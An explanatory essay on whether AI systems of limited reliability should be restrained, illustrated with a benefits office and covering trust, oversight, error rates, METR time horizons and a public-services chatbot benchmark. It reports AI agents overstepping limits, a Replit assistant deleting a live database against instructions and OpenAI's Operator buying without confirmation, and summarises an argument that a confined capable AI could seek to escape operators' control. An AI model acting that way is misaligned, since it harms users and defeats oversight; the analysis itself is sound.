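# Should AI systems that cannot be fully trusted be used to their fullest extent? The argument from limited reliability

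## What does it mean to say that an AI system cannot be fully trusted?

In the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI), the argument from limited reliability is that people should limit their use of an AI system that fails too often, or in ways nobody can predict, even where wider use would bring benefits. Restraint means using a system less than its abilities would allow. For example, a benefits office might use software only to draft letters, even though the software could decide thousands of claims a day.

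People often state the premise as "we cannot trust AI", which can mean two things. The philosopher Alberto Giubilini, writing about ChatGPT on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, separates them. In the first sense, the software makes too many mistakes, and users can find them only by doing the research it was supposed to save them. In the second, neither trust nor distrust is the right attitude to take to any tool. Only the first sense can support limiting the use of AI, since the second applies equally to lifts and nobody limits their use for that reason.

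### Trust and reliance

Reliance is a simpler notion than trust. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2026) adopts the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition that to rely on something to do a thing is to act on the supposition that it will do it. Sailors rely on the tide in this sense, and travellers rely on the ticket seller. The person relying need not believe the supposition. A caseworker who thinks poorly of some software but follows its recommendation because forty files are waiting relies on it as much as an enthusiast does. So telling staff to be sceptical does not protect claimants unless it changes what the staff do with the output.

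Trust requires more than reliance. Many philosophers hold that a person who sits on a chair relies on it without trusting it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) gives the classic account of the difference, defining trust as reliance on another's good will. In her example, someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves of a local shop, but customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there. Even after losing their trust, they can rely on the shopkeeper's interest in his profits, or on other people's fear of the new security guards. People who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because they had relied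 on his habits and not on his good will.

Later writers tend to drop the middle term, being let down, and treat every breach of trust as a betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* traces this to a careless reading of Baier. The term is worth keeping for public services, because a clerk who forgets to post a form has let the claimant down, but it would be strange to call this a betrayal. Most claimants also don't ask for an office's good will. They expect it to do what it owes them, so a workable definition of trust in this setting is reliance together with the expectation that the trusted party will honour its obligations.

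### Can anyone trust a machine?

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI said in its 2019 guidelines that the technology itself should be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that including the technology is a mistake. Ryan sorts accounts of trust into three families. Rational accounts treat trust as a prediction that the other party will perform. Affective accounts, such as Baier's, also require good will. Normative accounts require the trusted party to have a commitment and be answerable for keeping it. All three involve confidence, a belief in the other's competence, and vulnerability if that belief proves false, and Ryan grants that AI can meet these conditions. Affective and normative accounts add a motive and the possibility of betrayal. Ryan argues that AI fails here because it feels nothing towards the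 person relying on it and nobody can sensibly hold it responsible.

The remaining account is the rational one, which Ryan says describes reliance rather than trust. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour, but they would hardly say that they trust him.

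The case is persuasive to anyone who already thinks that motives matter, but that is what is disputed. Ferrario replies that every attempt to define trust as reliance plus some extra factor meets counterexamples. A small child trusts a parent without any rational assessment, which counts against the rational account, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her, which counts against Baier's. If no definition covers even human relationships, it is hard to see why one of them should rule machines out. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, had already rejected the assumption that only people can be trusted. In his later work Ferrario treats trust as a matter of degree. Roughly, the less someone monitors a system on which they appropriately rely, the more they trust it. *Caveat Usor* takes a middle position, that trusting a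 system means ceasing to question its output, but that sensible users stay ready to question it again at any sign of malfunction. Philosophers also disagree about systems whose workings nobody can explain. Baron thinks a good enough track record is sufficient for trusting them, while Fan thinks their opacity disqualifies them. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

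The argument for restraint does not depend on whose usage is right. In Ryan's usage, no machine can be trusted, not even the best, so saying that a system cannot be fully trusted gives no reason to restrict that system in particular. In Ferrario's, "not fully trusted" means roughly "still in need of checking", which is a claim about reliability and cost. Ryan does show that trust belongs with the people responsible for a machine. A claimant relies on the office's software, but she trusts or distrusts the office. If the software loses her claim, the people who chose it and put it to use have let her down, and calling the software untrustworthy can help them avoid blame.

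Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, go further and argue that moral trustworthiness would not help even if engineers could build it. Their example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores telephone allegations of child maltreatment. The call screener needs to know which scores to believe. Getting the scores from a person of perfect moral character instead would not help, because that person's goodness doesn't show whether a particular score is accurate. Character can justify trust when there is no record of performance. Someone might let a partner who has never cut hair give them a haircut, knowing that the partner will at least be careful. Software tested against known answers does have a record, and Dorsch and Deroy want it communicated. The screener would see a confidence level beside a score of 18 out of 20, since the same score deserves different treatment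 at 80% confidence than at 20%. They cite experiments in which confidence levels helped people decide when to rely on a system, provided the levels matched its actual performance.

Is that enough? For the narrow purpose of adjusting reliance, it may be, though one of the measures they propose will not do the job. The F1 score combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged cases that really are positive) with recall $R$ (the share of real positives that the system flags):

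$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Testers compute a system's overall reliability score over a whole set of cases, so it is the same for every call on a given day and cannot help a screener pick out the doubtful ones. The probability estimates that some models produce for individual cases, which Dorsch and Deroy also mention, are better suited to that. Dorsch and Deroy confine their claim to machine learning with a "ground truth", a set of correct answers to test against. No such set exists for a letter explaining a refusal. A well-chosen number also doesn't help a family that has gone through a needless investigation and wants someone to answer for it.

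### Reliable at what, and where?

Reliability is how often a system does a given task correctly under the conditions in which it is used. Software that reads typed application forms accurately may do badly on handwritten ones, or on typed ones in the month after the rules change, so it has no single, general reliability. Dorsch and Deroy add a condition adapted from the epistemologist Alvin Goldman: a reliable agent succeeds in actual cases and would also succeed in relevant cases that have not come up. A system might have a perfect record on last year's claims only because no claimant had two part-time jobs, a case it would have got wrong.

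Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a highly capable system can be unreliable, while a more limited one can be dependable within its range. They study AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions through other software, and use a notion of reliability from aviation and nuclear engineering that is broader than how often a system succeeds. This covers whether repeated runs give the same result, whether performance survives small changes in conditions, whether the system's stated confidence matches its results, and how bad the failures are. For systems that act on the world, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability, which is roughly whether people can repair what went wrong, and governability, which is roughly whether they can keep the system under control.

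### Three ways of falling short

The mildest shortfall is a known error rate. Suppose tests on a fair sample of real files show that a system misreads the claimant's income in 3 claims out of 100. The office can plan for this by comparing the rate with its staff's own or setting money aside for corrections. It can do more if it also knows where the errors fall. If the system always gets self-employed claimants wrong, the office can send those files to a person, but if the same number of errors occur at random, any file might contain one. As Rabanser and colleagues observe, a bare accuracy figure does not distinguish the two cases. They also say that failing in expected ways is preferable to failing rarely but unpredictably. That seems too strong as a general rule, since an office drafting routine letters would probably prefer one unpredictable error in a thousand letters to a predictable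 failure in every fifth.

An unknown error rate is a different problem, because the system may be excellent. Perhaps nobody has tested it, or the tests used tidier files than the office receives. Dorsch and Deroy describe users of a screening tool who ran it repeatedly on the same case and saw the score change without any obvious change in the inputs. From this they learned only that they did not know how often the tool was wrong. This reason for restraint should in principle no longer apply once there is good evidence about the error rate, though how much of that evidence testing before use can provide is disputed.

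The remaining shortfall concerns authority. A system may do its assigned task well and still exceed the authority it was given. Baier analyses trust as a three-place relation, in which one person trusts another with some particular thing and leaves them some discretion in looking after it. In her example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. However kind his intentions, he has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter. Rabanser and colleagues cite two incidents that fit this pattern, although intentions are not at issue in them. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the confirmation its user was meant to give. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be a system that is asked to draft a letter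 about a missing payslip and also suspends the payment.

An error rate for the task would not reflect this, because the letter might be perfect. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score compliance with set limits separately, whether or not a breach does visible harm. They keep this safety score out of their overall average, which could otherwise make an agent look fine if it behaved safely 99% of the time and did catastrophic damage in the other 1%. Baier notes that normal people pick up cues about the limits of what others have entrusted to them. An office cannot count on software to do this, and the Replit case suggests that writing the limits down is not always enough either, so it is safer to withhold the means of exceeding them.

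### What "fullest extent" covers

Extent of use has four dimensions: the range of tasks people give a system, its freedom to act without approval, the number of cases it handles, and its access to records and other software. The benefits office has three broad options. If the system drafts letters, its task is narrow, it needs to read only one file at a time, and a member of staff signs each letter. If it recommends decisions, it does the harder work of weighing evidence and applying rules, and it probably needs income records, but an officer still decides. If it decides claims, nobody approves individual outcomes, and it needs the power to start and stop payments.

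The dimensions of use can vary separately. The office could let the system draft all 50,000 of a year's letters, which is narrow use at full volume. It could also let the system decide claims outright, but only for 200 renewals in which the claimant's circumstances have not changed. With an error rate of 3%, the first choice yields about 1,500 faulty letters for staff to catch and the second about 6 wrong decisions. Limiting the number of cases reduces the damage from errors, even when the error rate is unknown. Restricting access limits what a system can do outside its authority, so a system that cannot reach the payment software, for example, cannot suspend a payment.

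A system's label is a poor guide to how much freedom it has to act. The Allegheny tool is described as a decision aid, but an investigation is mandatory when its score meets a set threshold. The screener decides only on the other calls, so the tool's freedom to act depends on the score it produces.

### Forms of human oversight

Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person can check, correct or stop what a system does. It usually takes one of three forms, which differ in when the person gets involved.

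Approval of each output means that nothing takes effect until someone accepts it. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes this arrangement in programming, where the developer remains the main decision-maker and may inspect, modify or reject whatever the agent produces. In the benefits office, an officer signs the letter or confirms the recommendation. This takes staff time on every case, and the officer sees only the final product. The same paper notes that in some multi-agent systems, one agent's output becomes the next one's input with little checking of its meaning, so the officer can receive a fluent, plausible draft that contains an early misreading.

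Monitoring with power to intervene lets the system act while a person watches the flow of cases and can pause the system. A supervisor might see that refusals have doubled since Monday and halt it before the next batch goes out. This takes far less labour per case, but the supervisor can't spot errors that leave the overall pattern unchanged, such as one wrongly refused claimant in an ordinary week.

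Review afterwards means checking a sample of finished cases, or reopening those in which a claimant appeals. It lets the system run at full speed and can give the office the error rate it lacked at the start. An office can combine it with the other forms, for instance by approving every refusal in advance and sampling the awards later. How many errors the checkers catch under any of these arrangements has to be measured. Even with good reviewers, review afterwards is limited because it comes after the decision has taken effect. If the system wrongly stops a claimant's payment in March, back pay can replace the money, but it may come too late if she lost her flat in May.

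## Why would limited reliability justify restraint?

A payment that the office restores only after the claimant has lost her flat is the kind of harm on which the argument from limited reliability depends. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system fails at some rate, or in ways that nobody knows.
2. In this use, a failure does harm that nobody would catch or repair in time.
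3. The benefits of this use do not outweigh that harm.
4. Therefore, people should limit this use.

The conclusion limits only a particular use of a system. The same software might draft letters and stop payments with the same error rate, yet Premise 2 might hold only for the payments because an officer reads every letter before it goes out. Anyone who wants to lift a limit can therefore try to improve the system, strengthen the checks around it, or refine the estimate of its benefits.

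A right of appeal does not automatically defeat premise 2. An essay in Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, describes a hypothetical case in which most of the parents appealing against their children's low grades are wealthy, and the grades were correct. If fallible human reviewers raise those grades, the appeals add errors. At a benefits office, the claimants least able to appeal may also be those hurt most by a wrong refusal.

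Premise 3 has to include what people lose when an office holds back from using AI. In *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts "risks of inaction" among the AI risks that governments should manage. A claimant who waits three months for an officer to reach her file is also harmed, even though no machine made a mistake.

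### Three reasons for the same limit

Suppose the office is deciding whether software may refuse disability claims without an officer's approval. It could forbid this for three different reasons, and the reason determines what should lead it to reverse the decision.

The office might be worried about expected harm. Suppose it has tested the software on a fair sample of its own files and found that it refuses 3 of every 100 eligible claimants. The office limits the software's use because it judges that too many of those refused would miss their rent before an appeal succeeded. Better performance or faster appeals would justify lifting the limit, since either would reduce the expected harm. Once that harm was low enough, keeping the limit would be as hard to defend as dropping it too early.

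Or the office might have only the supplier's assurances about the failure rate. The software could still be better than the staff, so it is not obvious why the lack of other evidence should count against using it. The best answer is probably that the harm from wrongly going ahead is harder to undo than the harm from wrongly waiting. If the office waits a year and the software turns out to be good, claimants have lost a year of quicker decisions. If it goes ahead and the software turns out to be bad, people will have lost their homes by the time the office finds out. This reasoning is weaker where waiting can also do irreversible damage, as in medicine.

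If the office limits its use of the software because it doesn't know how reliable the software is, it could work towards lifting the limit by testing the software on live claims while officers decide the same claims independently. Such testing is harder for general-purpose systems. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, explains in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that nobody can see all the ways an opaque model might fail or test every way people might use it, and that there are few past incidents from which to estimate risks.

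Testing a system also doesn't settle what failure rate is acceptable. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable rate for high-risk AI. The paper calls for public deliberation comparable to the expert process that gave aviation its standard of one in a billion. Agreement will be hardest to reach in work such as emergency response, where people used to act on instinct and there is no accident record to base a figure on.

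Finally, the office might think that it owes claimants a decision by someone who answers for it. Even if the software always reached the conclusion the best officers would reach, a claimant could object that nobody had decided her case. Premise 1 would be false in that situation, if failing means getting the answer wrong, so this is a separate argument for the same limit, and no technical improvement would remove it. People often mix this argument with worries about error. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational failures at the University of Bath, does so in *Governments are rushing to embrace AI. They should think twice*. He warns that machines get things wrong more often than governments assume, which better software would fix, and then asks whether governments should cede control to machines even if they become accurate.

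### Can anyone manage current AI as engineered software?

Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, takes the worry about ignorance furthest. He argues in an article for BCS, the British professional body for computing, that using current AI in serious contexts is irresponsible because nobody can manage it as engineers manage other software. He uses "current AI" to mean systems built on large neural networks, including chatbots such as ChatGPT.

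Boiten's argument depends on compositionality, the principle that engineers can understand a whole system from its parts and how they fit together. Conventional benefits software might have one part that works out a claimant's age and another that looks up the weekly rate. Engineers can test each part separately, and if the rate table is wrong, they can correct it and rerun the old tests to check that nothing else broke. A neural network has no such parts. Training sets the strengths of millions of connections, and all of them take part in every computation. The formula for each unit is exact, but it explains little about what the whole network does. Boiten calls this behaviour "emergent" and regards it as close to the opposite of compositional.

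That leaves only tests of the complete system, which he calls a drop in the ocean. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, and engineers can't meaningfully measure how much of the system a set of tests has covered. Many of these systems can also give different outputs for the same input, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the system will get the same case right next time. Retraining to remove one fault may introduce others elsewhere. Boiten also doesn't expect much from a human in the loop, who can explain an outcome only by working through the input from scratch. In a benefits office, that would use up most of the time the software was meant to save.

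He concludes that professionals should avoid current AI in "any serious application", and he calls AI safety work that relies entirely on testing "intellectually dishonest". But he accepts a neural network as a component of a larger system if its scope is limited and people or other software can reliably detect its errors. He also accepts neural networks for work such as weather forecasting, where people have always expected probabilities. He has some hope for hybrids that combine neural networks with explicit models of knowledge.

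People can measure how often such a system fails even though, as Boiten shows, nobody can guarantee its behaviour from its design. A random sample of 2,000 files is a tiny fraction of all possible files, but it can give a good estimate of the error rate among similar files, much as a poll of 2,000 voters can for an electorate. Offices also judge their officers by their records, without being able to examine how their minds work. *Bounding the Black Box* recommends standards that specify what a system must demonstrably do before anyone deploys it, and cites the statistical tolerances in drug approval as a precedent. Sampling is poor at finding failures that occur once in a million cases, and it cannot show what will happen after the benefit rules change, so Boiten's argument is strongest for rare disasters and new conditions. It goes too far when it rules out every serious use, including those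 in which errors are common enough to count and easy enough to correct.

The New Lines Institute (2026), an American think tank, reaches a narrower conclusion. It finds that language models have improved on measures of capability without matching gains in real-world reliability and guarantees. It considers even the most capable models unsafe to use unsupervised where failures would cause harm. Better results could overturn this judgement, because it is based on the record so far. Boiten, by contrast, expects more data and effort to bring no fundamental gain in reliability, although he says he would be happy to be wrong.

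In *The limits of AI*, Bhardwaj classifies AI systems by people's experience with them instead of by their design. He calls AI "reliable" if people have tested it in well-understood circumstances, as with mail sorting and basic translation, and "frontier" if its workings are opaque and its effects largely untested, as with new large language models. In policing, healthcare and social services, he would allow untested or opaque systems only under stringent human oversight. Much modern translation software runs on neural networks, so Boiten's test would exclude some systems that Bhardwaj's would allow.

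Bhardwaj's test is more useful for an office, because a system can acquire a track record while its basic design stays the same. But he applies the labels to kinds of technology rather than tasks. A tool that translates "closed on Monday" correctly may still garble the deadline in a letter about an appeal. His main example of harm, the Dutch benefits scandal, involved a risk-scoring system rather than a new language model, so a familiar kind of technology isn't necessarily safe.

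### What would a perfect system still lack?

The philosopher Christine Susienka gives the fullest defence of the view that people deserve a human decision even if the software never errs. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), she starts from the duties that come with particular roles, such as a doctor's duties to their own patients or a judge's to defendants. When someone in such a role makes a life-changing decision about a person, they owe that person what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people deserve simply as human moral agents. Susienka thinks showing this respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight", which means endorsing the judgement for this particular person while aware of what it will do to that person's life. On her account, AI cannot do this because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability, and an official who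 merely reads out the system's conclusion does not do it either.

She thinks the decision-makers lose something too. She cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. An officer who has to refuse the same kind of claim every month may come to think the rule is cruel and press for a change. If software applies the rule flawlessly, perhaps nobody at the office will have that thought.

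Susienka overstates some of this. She writes that we learn nothing about an individual case from probability, but a patient learns something useful when a surgeon says that an operation works nine times in ten. She also tends to compare software with a judge or doctor who takes the decision seriously, whereas an officer who signs forty refusals in a morning bears very little moral weight. She sees this danger when the officer is approving a machine's output, and quotes Karen Yeung's warning that such people can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. Her argument therefore requires enough officers with enough time for each case, and claimants may have to wait longer.

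She applies it only to some decisions, most likely those about liberty, health and relationships, and wants the public to settle the boundaries. It would probably cover a refusal of disability benefit, but it would not cover a change of address. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, for instance when the alternative is a long delay, and she would not stop people from choosing an AI judge.

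*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) is mostly about being answerable for a decision, which is different from giving a person recognition. It argues, much as Ryan does, that a patient's trust places an obligation on a clinician that no machine could bear. An institution could meet much of this concern by naming an official who must explain every automated decision and fix any mistakes. This would not satisfy Susienka, who also objects to correct decisions.

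Measures that reduce errors can also reduce people's responsibility for decisions. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a person who oversees delivery drones and becomes bored or distracted. Software that restricts the overseer's choices could make the flights safer, but it could also undermine the moral responsibility that the operator put a person there to bear. Similarly, if the benefits office stopped its officers from overriding the software whenever their record of overrides was poor, it might make fewer wrong refusals, but the officers would be less responsible for the decisions.

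### People are unreliable too

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) call the most familiar objection the "Awful Human Argument", which holds that people are biased, slow and impulsive, so machines can decide better. One of its supporters, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, values algorithms because they can remove "noise", or unwanted variability, such as two officers deciding identical claims differently.

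The objection is a fair correction to a limit based on expected harm. If officers wrongly refuse 6 eligible claimants in 100, software that wrongly refuses 3 may be an improvement, so premise 3 needs the officers' record as its baseline. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) discusses the work of the legal scholar Aziz Huq and finds no reason to prefer human errors unless machine errors are harder to remedy. Susienka cites Huq as an advocate of a right to a human decision, but according to The Regulatory Review, Huq wants "better machines rather than their substitution with humans". The qualification about remedies matters because a single system can repeat one misreading across thousands of files before anyone notices.

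Solove and Matsumi reply that human and machine decisions differ in kind rather than in quality. Machines push decisions towards whatever people can count, as happens when a magazine ranks law schools by a formula and leaves out what the formula cannot measure. In a benefits office, "Can this man live safely on his own?" might become "How many times did he go into hospital last year?" Software could answer the second question almost perfectly, and its low error rate would hide that the office had stopped asking the first. This is a good reason to check what a system's score measures. The objection is much weaker when the original question was numerical, such as whether a claimant's savings are below a limit. Solove and Matsumi also do not show that overworked officers pay much attention to the details that software leaves out.

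Knowing that officers get 6 cases in 100 wrong does not help us estimate how often untested software does, so pointing to human error does not resolve the uncertainty about the software.

### Nobody fully trusts any tool

The premises require reliability, and evidence of it, that fit the stakes. They don't require perfection, so it is no objection that people take medicines and depend on colleagues without fully trusting either. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that getting from everyday reliability to the level of aviation takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence. A month of accurate appointment reminders may justify sending more reminders, but it is very weak evidence for letting the same software refuse claims.

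Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people with good character, trained judgement and a minimum of knowledge about a system can use it responsibly even if they cannot see how it reaches its outputs. Skilled people notice what a situation requires in ways that no one can write down as rules. Wood and Rebera observe that if anyone could, engineers would probably have built the rules into the system already.

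In one of Wood and Rebera's examples, a security service's software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human who reviews the video sees no weapon and takes no further action. This safeguard works only because the software can do no more than flag people, and Wood and Rebera agree that the danger is far greater once a system can act on its own identifications. They also concede that a person in the loop may understand too little, react too slowly or defer to the machine. Since they treat judgement as a finite resource, their position suits experienced staff reviewing a few cases better than a small team reviewing 50,000. They also hold that qualities such as judgement cannot be quantified, which leaves an office with no obvious way to show that its staff have enough of it for the task.

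### Is there a duty to hand decisions to whatever errs least?

The law professor Orly Lobel reverses the argument in *Automation Rights* (2024). She finds it puzzling that lawmakers are keener to have a human in the loop when the stakes are higher, despite what she sees as strong evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields. She proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty to deploy it, wherever it outperforms people. In some circumstances, the law would even forbid human intervention.

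Lobel accuses her opponents of a double standard, because they count a machine's failures and ignore the harm done by existing arrangements. She wants comparisons on six points:

- current performance, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed
- how many people each can serve
- how well anyone can explain the decisions
- how easily anyone can trace failures
- the prospects for improvement
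- who is liable

Her best precedent is an aviation rule that requires automation because the risk is high. It allows aircraft to fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments meet accuracy requirements and the autopilot is flying.

The duty in the precedent also presupposes that reliability has been measured. Keeping to an altitude is a narrow task with a measurable right answer, and the instruments must meet a standard before the rule applies. A limit set because a system's reliability is unknown remains in place until someone produces comparable evidence. Lobel does not always supply it. She supports self-driving vehicles by citing a figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, but that figure describes crashes with human drivers and does not show how often a machine would crash in the same traffic.

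Even good evidence that a machine errs less than people might not justify removing the people. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that users should treat a system's output as one reason among others, not as a replacement for their own judgement, partly to keep human expertise from declining. Whether this also improves decisions depends on what the user knows. An officer who has read a doctor's letter that the software never received can improve on its recommendation. If she has the same information as the software and worse judgement, her input will tend to make the decision worse, and Lobel's case for leaving her out is then strong.

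Susienka would object even then. She and Lobel disagree about what the office owes people, so accuracy figures cannot settle the matter. Lobel has a strong reply: an officer who wrongly refuses a claimant, when better software would have paid her, does not show her much respect either. Susienka's position is most plausible where the decision is grave and the loss in accuracy is small. Both could accept software as the default with a human decision for anyone who asks, except in cases where Lobel would forbid human intervention.

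### Can limits on use make a very capable system safe?

The argument from limited reliability assumes that people can make a system safer by giving it less to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superhuman AI, reject this assumption for very capable systems. Their online supplement, *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, considers a proposal they heard from senior people in the field. A company would build an extremely persuasive AI and use it only to convince politicians to ban dangerous AI development. The AI would need no robots or laboratory because it would only have to talk.

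Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the task only looks harmless. To change the minds of wary people, the system would have to predict their reactions in detail and steer them towards an unlikely result. Abilities that general would also work outside persuasion, just as an AI trained to drive red cars well could also drive blue ones. The system could also notice that it would achieve its goals more easily outside its operators' control.

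Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a tighter restriction, under which an AI would produce only mathematical proofs and a trusted program would check them, so people would hardly need to deal with the AI's output. They object that nobody has named a theorem whose proof would stop another developer from building something dangerous. In their view, people who make such proposals expect the safety of a narrow system and the benefits of an almost unrestricted one.

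This is a strong objection to plans for saving the world with a powerful but confined AI. It matters less for a benefits office, which can gain from a task as narrow as drafting its letters. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning would still matter if the office used a model far more capable than the job requires. Limiting the model's tasks would not remove its other abilities, so the office would be relying on access controls to contain them. A less capable model that writes adequate letters would avoid this problem.

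## How reliable are current systems, and can that be known before use?

The benefits office has to know how often each candidate model gets a letter wrong before it can choose one that writes adequate letters and can do little else. Developers and outside testers publish many results on the hardest tasks AI models can do, but far fewer on how reliably the models do easier ones, and very few of those concern benefits letters.

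### Succeeding half the time

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of their progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR hires professionals to attempt its tasks, which come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

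$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model can run unattended.

METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. It could not be more exact because only 5 of its 228 tasks were that long. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the 95% confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours.

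The horizon is much shorter if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data as of October 2026, puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success and 70 minutes for 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, was at 5.9 hours and 66 minutes. The 50% horizon roughly doubled between the two models, while the 80% horizon, which matters more to an office, rose by only four minutes. These estimates are very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval around the 70-minute figure runs from 27 to 170 minutes.

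Most offices would want far better than 80%. The two figures for Opus 4.6 imply that $b$ is about 0.6, and the formula then gives a 95% horizon of about five minutes and a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The formula may also be wrong at such high success rates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. In that range, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. The 20-second figure is therefore only a rough estimate, but it suggests that a model's 50% horizon is much longer than the tasks it can do dependably.

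Very different patterns of failure can also produce the same 50% success rate. METR reports that on tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. An office can plan around failures only when they are consistent.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph with a success threshold of only 50% does not address reliability at all. This is slightly overstated, since the same curve also gives the 80% figure, but the 50% figure caused the panic he describes.

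METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, because they are self-contained and a program can score the result. The people it times also start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, but an experienced colleague might need less. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports that, in OpenAI's data on tasks inside the company, the length of task that AI could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

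*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November 2026. The update covers longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Deciding whether a claimant can live safely on his own probably has more in common with these tasks than with fixing a program that either runs or doesn't.

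### Asking chatbots about public services

Explaining the benefit rules is much closer to the office's work. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a study for the British research organisation the Open Data Institute (ODI), tested chatbots on this task. The researchers had a language model write questions and reference answers from 2,781 pages of the government website gov.uk. Each question came from an imagined person of a given age, education and income, and its wording imitated posts on online forums.

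The researchers tested 11 models: Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash, four ChatGPT models and five that anyone can download, including two of Meta's Llama models. Several were small, cheap versions, and none could search the web. The dataset has 22,066 questions, but the researchers asked most models only 7,355 of them and the ChatGPT models only 500.

To score an answer, software split it into separate claims, and a language model checked each claim against the reference answer. If the answer makes $C$ claims, the reference supports $S$ of them and the reference itself contains $K$ facts, then:

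$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right)$$

The final score, $F_1@K$, combines $P$ and $R$ as the ordinary $F_1$ score does.

For instance, if the reference has 5 facts and the chatbot makes 10 claims, 6 of them supported, then $P$ is 0.6, $R$ is 1 and the score is 0.75.

Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The medians were higher because a minority of bad answers lowered the averages. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, had a median of 0.96, an average of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.33. The average and standard deviation would be about the same if one answer in seven had scored zero and the rest about 0.94. The real distribution was surely less tidy, but a user who sampled a few answers could easily conclude that the chatbot was excellent.

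Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* gives examples of bad answers. A Llama model answered that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order. Another model wrongly answered that someone caring for an orphaned child could get Guardian's Allowance only if they were the guardian of a child who had died. Someone who believed this might never apply, and the government would have no record of the mistake.

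The chatbots almost never declined to answer. Without examples to follow, their refusal rates ranged from 0% to 1.37%. The detector mislabelled about 0.67% of ordinary answers as refusals, so only the highest rate is clearly more than detector error. Every question had an answer on gov.uk, so a perfect system would not have declined any. But some chatbots gave a run of very poor answers and still seldom declined, which should worry an office. The ODI considers no advice better than bad advice on such questions.

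On average, the chatbots made between 5 and 17 more claims per answer than the references did. When the researchers showed them three short examples, six gave shorter answers, but five of those six also became less accurate.

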